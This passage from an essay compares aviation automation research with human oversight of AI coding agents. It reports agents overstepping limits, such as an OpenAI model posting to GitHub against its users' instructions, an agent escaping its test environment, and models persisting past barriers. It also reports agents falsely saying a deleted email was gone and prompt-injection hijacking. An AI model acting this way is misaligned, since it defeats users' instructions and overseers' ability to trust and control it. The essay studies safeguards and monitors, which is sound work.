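This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the old review was unnecessary, or the automated reviews were good enough to replace it. Damage may also take longer to appear, and He and colleagues did not measure outages or how hard the code will be to maintain. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so its experience may not be typical. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar lack of review in open-source projects,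 where most pull requests produced jointly by people and AI were closed without an explicit review.

Longer tasks give a supervisor more to check and more chances to intervene. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when the company's own researchers used coding agents from January to July 2026, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with an uncertain outcome. The figure is not an error rate, because an intervention may have rescued the task or only added a preference. It suggests that agents doing longer work still depended on people who could redirect them.

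By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Researchers who did nothing but check that work would have about 19 minutes for each hour of it. They could check a well-organized summary of an hour's work in that time, but probably not every step.

Even a reviewer with enough time may not find the problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, or visibly failed those checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even though they felt confident. Some made only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

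The shop's program has a silent defect of this kind. Its tests pass, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers sometimes treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. The paper also found that developers supervise agents before the work starts, by setting limits and planning with the agent. At that stage, the engineer might avoid the problem by deciding what should happen to customers with two numbers. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs passing review, and eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, which suggests another compromise. For the shop, the obvious milestone is just before the agent deletes anything.

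### What OpenAI changed after its agents exceeded instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work unattended for very long periods. While it was working on a benchmark, its users told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, despite restrictions that should have prevented it from reaching GitHub.

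After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it built new evaluations from the observed failures and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of the model's actions and can pause the session and alert the user. The user can then review what happened and let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had intervened.

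Improved inspection is mainly an interface change. The training and the monitor are architecture changes, since they alter how the model behaves and add a point where control passes to a person. OpenAI monitored whole sequences because each action can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. In the shop's database, copying numbers to a new column and deleting an unneeded column are each routine, but doing both without checking that every number was copied can lose data.

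OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI published no catch rate, and the model did not always misbehave in the same way when a situation was replayed. The first version also interrupted users too often. OpenAI has been adjusting it since, but as with any alarm, fewer interruptions may mean more missed misbehavior.

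Also in July 2026, according to the consultancy EY, an OpenAI agent undergoing a security evaluation escaped its test environment, and its actions led to a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its choices in both cases show that a leading developer did not consider better displays sufficient. Establishing that its new architecture is adequate would take a longer record and outside testing.

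### Explanations in words

AI agents can comment on problems their programmers did not foresee, which Norman thought no autopilot of his time could do. The shop's agent, for example, could report that 30 customers have two phone numbers, even if nobody had programmed it to check for that.

But an agent's account of what it did may be clear to its supervisor and still be wrong. TechCentral.ie, a technology news site, describes an agent that had no tool for deleting an email. It wiped its own local mail setup and reported that the message was gone, although the original was still on the mail provider's server.

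*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when developers objected to what an agent had done. The overall rate of such problems fell over time, but agents' inaccurate reports about their own work and violations of developers' constraints each made up a growing share. These two problems did not necessarily become more common, because the overall rate was falling. However, the method can't detect false reports that developers believed, and those may be the most dangerous ones.

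An agent's statements can also be accurate without preventing harm. In one of OpenAI's incidents, the model openly stated, in its comments to the user and its recorded reasoning, that it was trying to get around a safety control. Observability was good, but somebody or something still had to read the statement and act on it. In the nurse study, annotations also did not protect people from misleading predictions. Anthropic treats checks on actions and checks on reasoning as complementary, since a model's actions could reveal what its reasoning conceals, or the reverse.

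### Which aviation findings transfer

The finding that people monitor reliable machines poorly carries over best to AI agents. Anthropic's testers paid less attention as prompts accumulated, and participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed defects that produced no visible failure. The two results come from different kinds of task, and both agree with decades of research on other automation. Automatic protections can also fail. Anthropic's check missed some dangerous commands in every set the company published except one test of planted instructions.

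The time condition also applies to AI agents, but software often leaves more time to recover. An agent may delete a column in a second, far too fast for anyone to intervene, but if the shop keeps old columns for 30 days, the engineer has 30 days to notice. By contrast, nobody can restore an aircraft to its position before a dive. Making actions reversible is therefore one of the most attractive remedies for AI agents, although it does not help once a secret has become public. Using Claude, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, but that rate would still mean 8,000 irreversible actions in every million.

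Loss of skill is more of a conjecture. One participant in interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were getting rusty, and twelve of the 21 users surveyed in *Hedwig* worried about losing their understanding of their own code, but these are fears and impressions. To test them, researchers would need to measure how well developers repair a program after months of leaving such work to an agent, and compare them with developers who had kept doing it themselves. The lumberjack effect is equally uncertain with AI agents, since researchers still disagree about it in control rooms.

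Some of the aviation methods do not transfer easily. Degani and Heymann's test needs a complete list of the machine's states, which nobody can make for an AI model that accepts any request in ordinary language. Engineers could still apply the test to the permission settings around the model, for example to check whether a user could believe that every command needs approval when the current mode lets some commands run without it.

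The biggest difference is that an agent may try to get around its limits. If engineers cap how far an autopilot can turn the wheel, the autopilot doesn't look for another way to turn it. OpenAI found that its earlier models usually stopped when they reached such a barrier, while the long-running model often kept trying. Outsiders can also hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page or file, an attack known as *prompt injection*. Unlike an altimeter's accidental error, these instructions may be written to get past the safeguards. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison would like more independent confirmation and doubts that the check could stop every prompt injection.

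This difference strengthens the case for layered control but weakens the aviation evidence for it. Agents need limits that withstand a persistent search for weaknesses. Research on autopilots offers little guidance on building such limits, and security engineering probably offers more.

Agents also lack an equivalent of the public accident record. Most accounts of their failures come from the companies that build them, which choose what to publish. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that organizations using agents insist on access to incident records and on independent review. It also recommends assigning oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene meaningfully. This closely resembles Pritchett's two questions, whether a person could recognize a failure and whether they could recover from it.

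None of these studies compares the four remedies on the same task. Woods calls for tests of how well people and agents coordinate when an event disrupts their work, and whether they can resume it afterward. A researcher could give each group of engineers the shop's database and a different version of the agent, change the requirements halfway through, and count how many phone numbers remain. The experiment would be fairly easy to run, because the researcher could restore the database after every trial.
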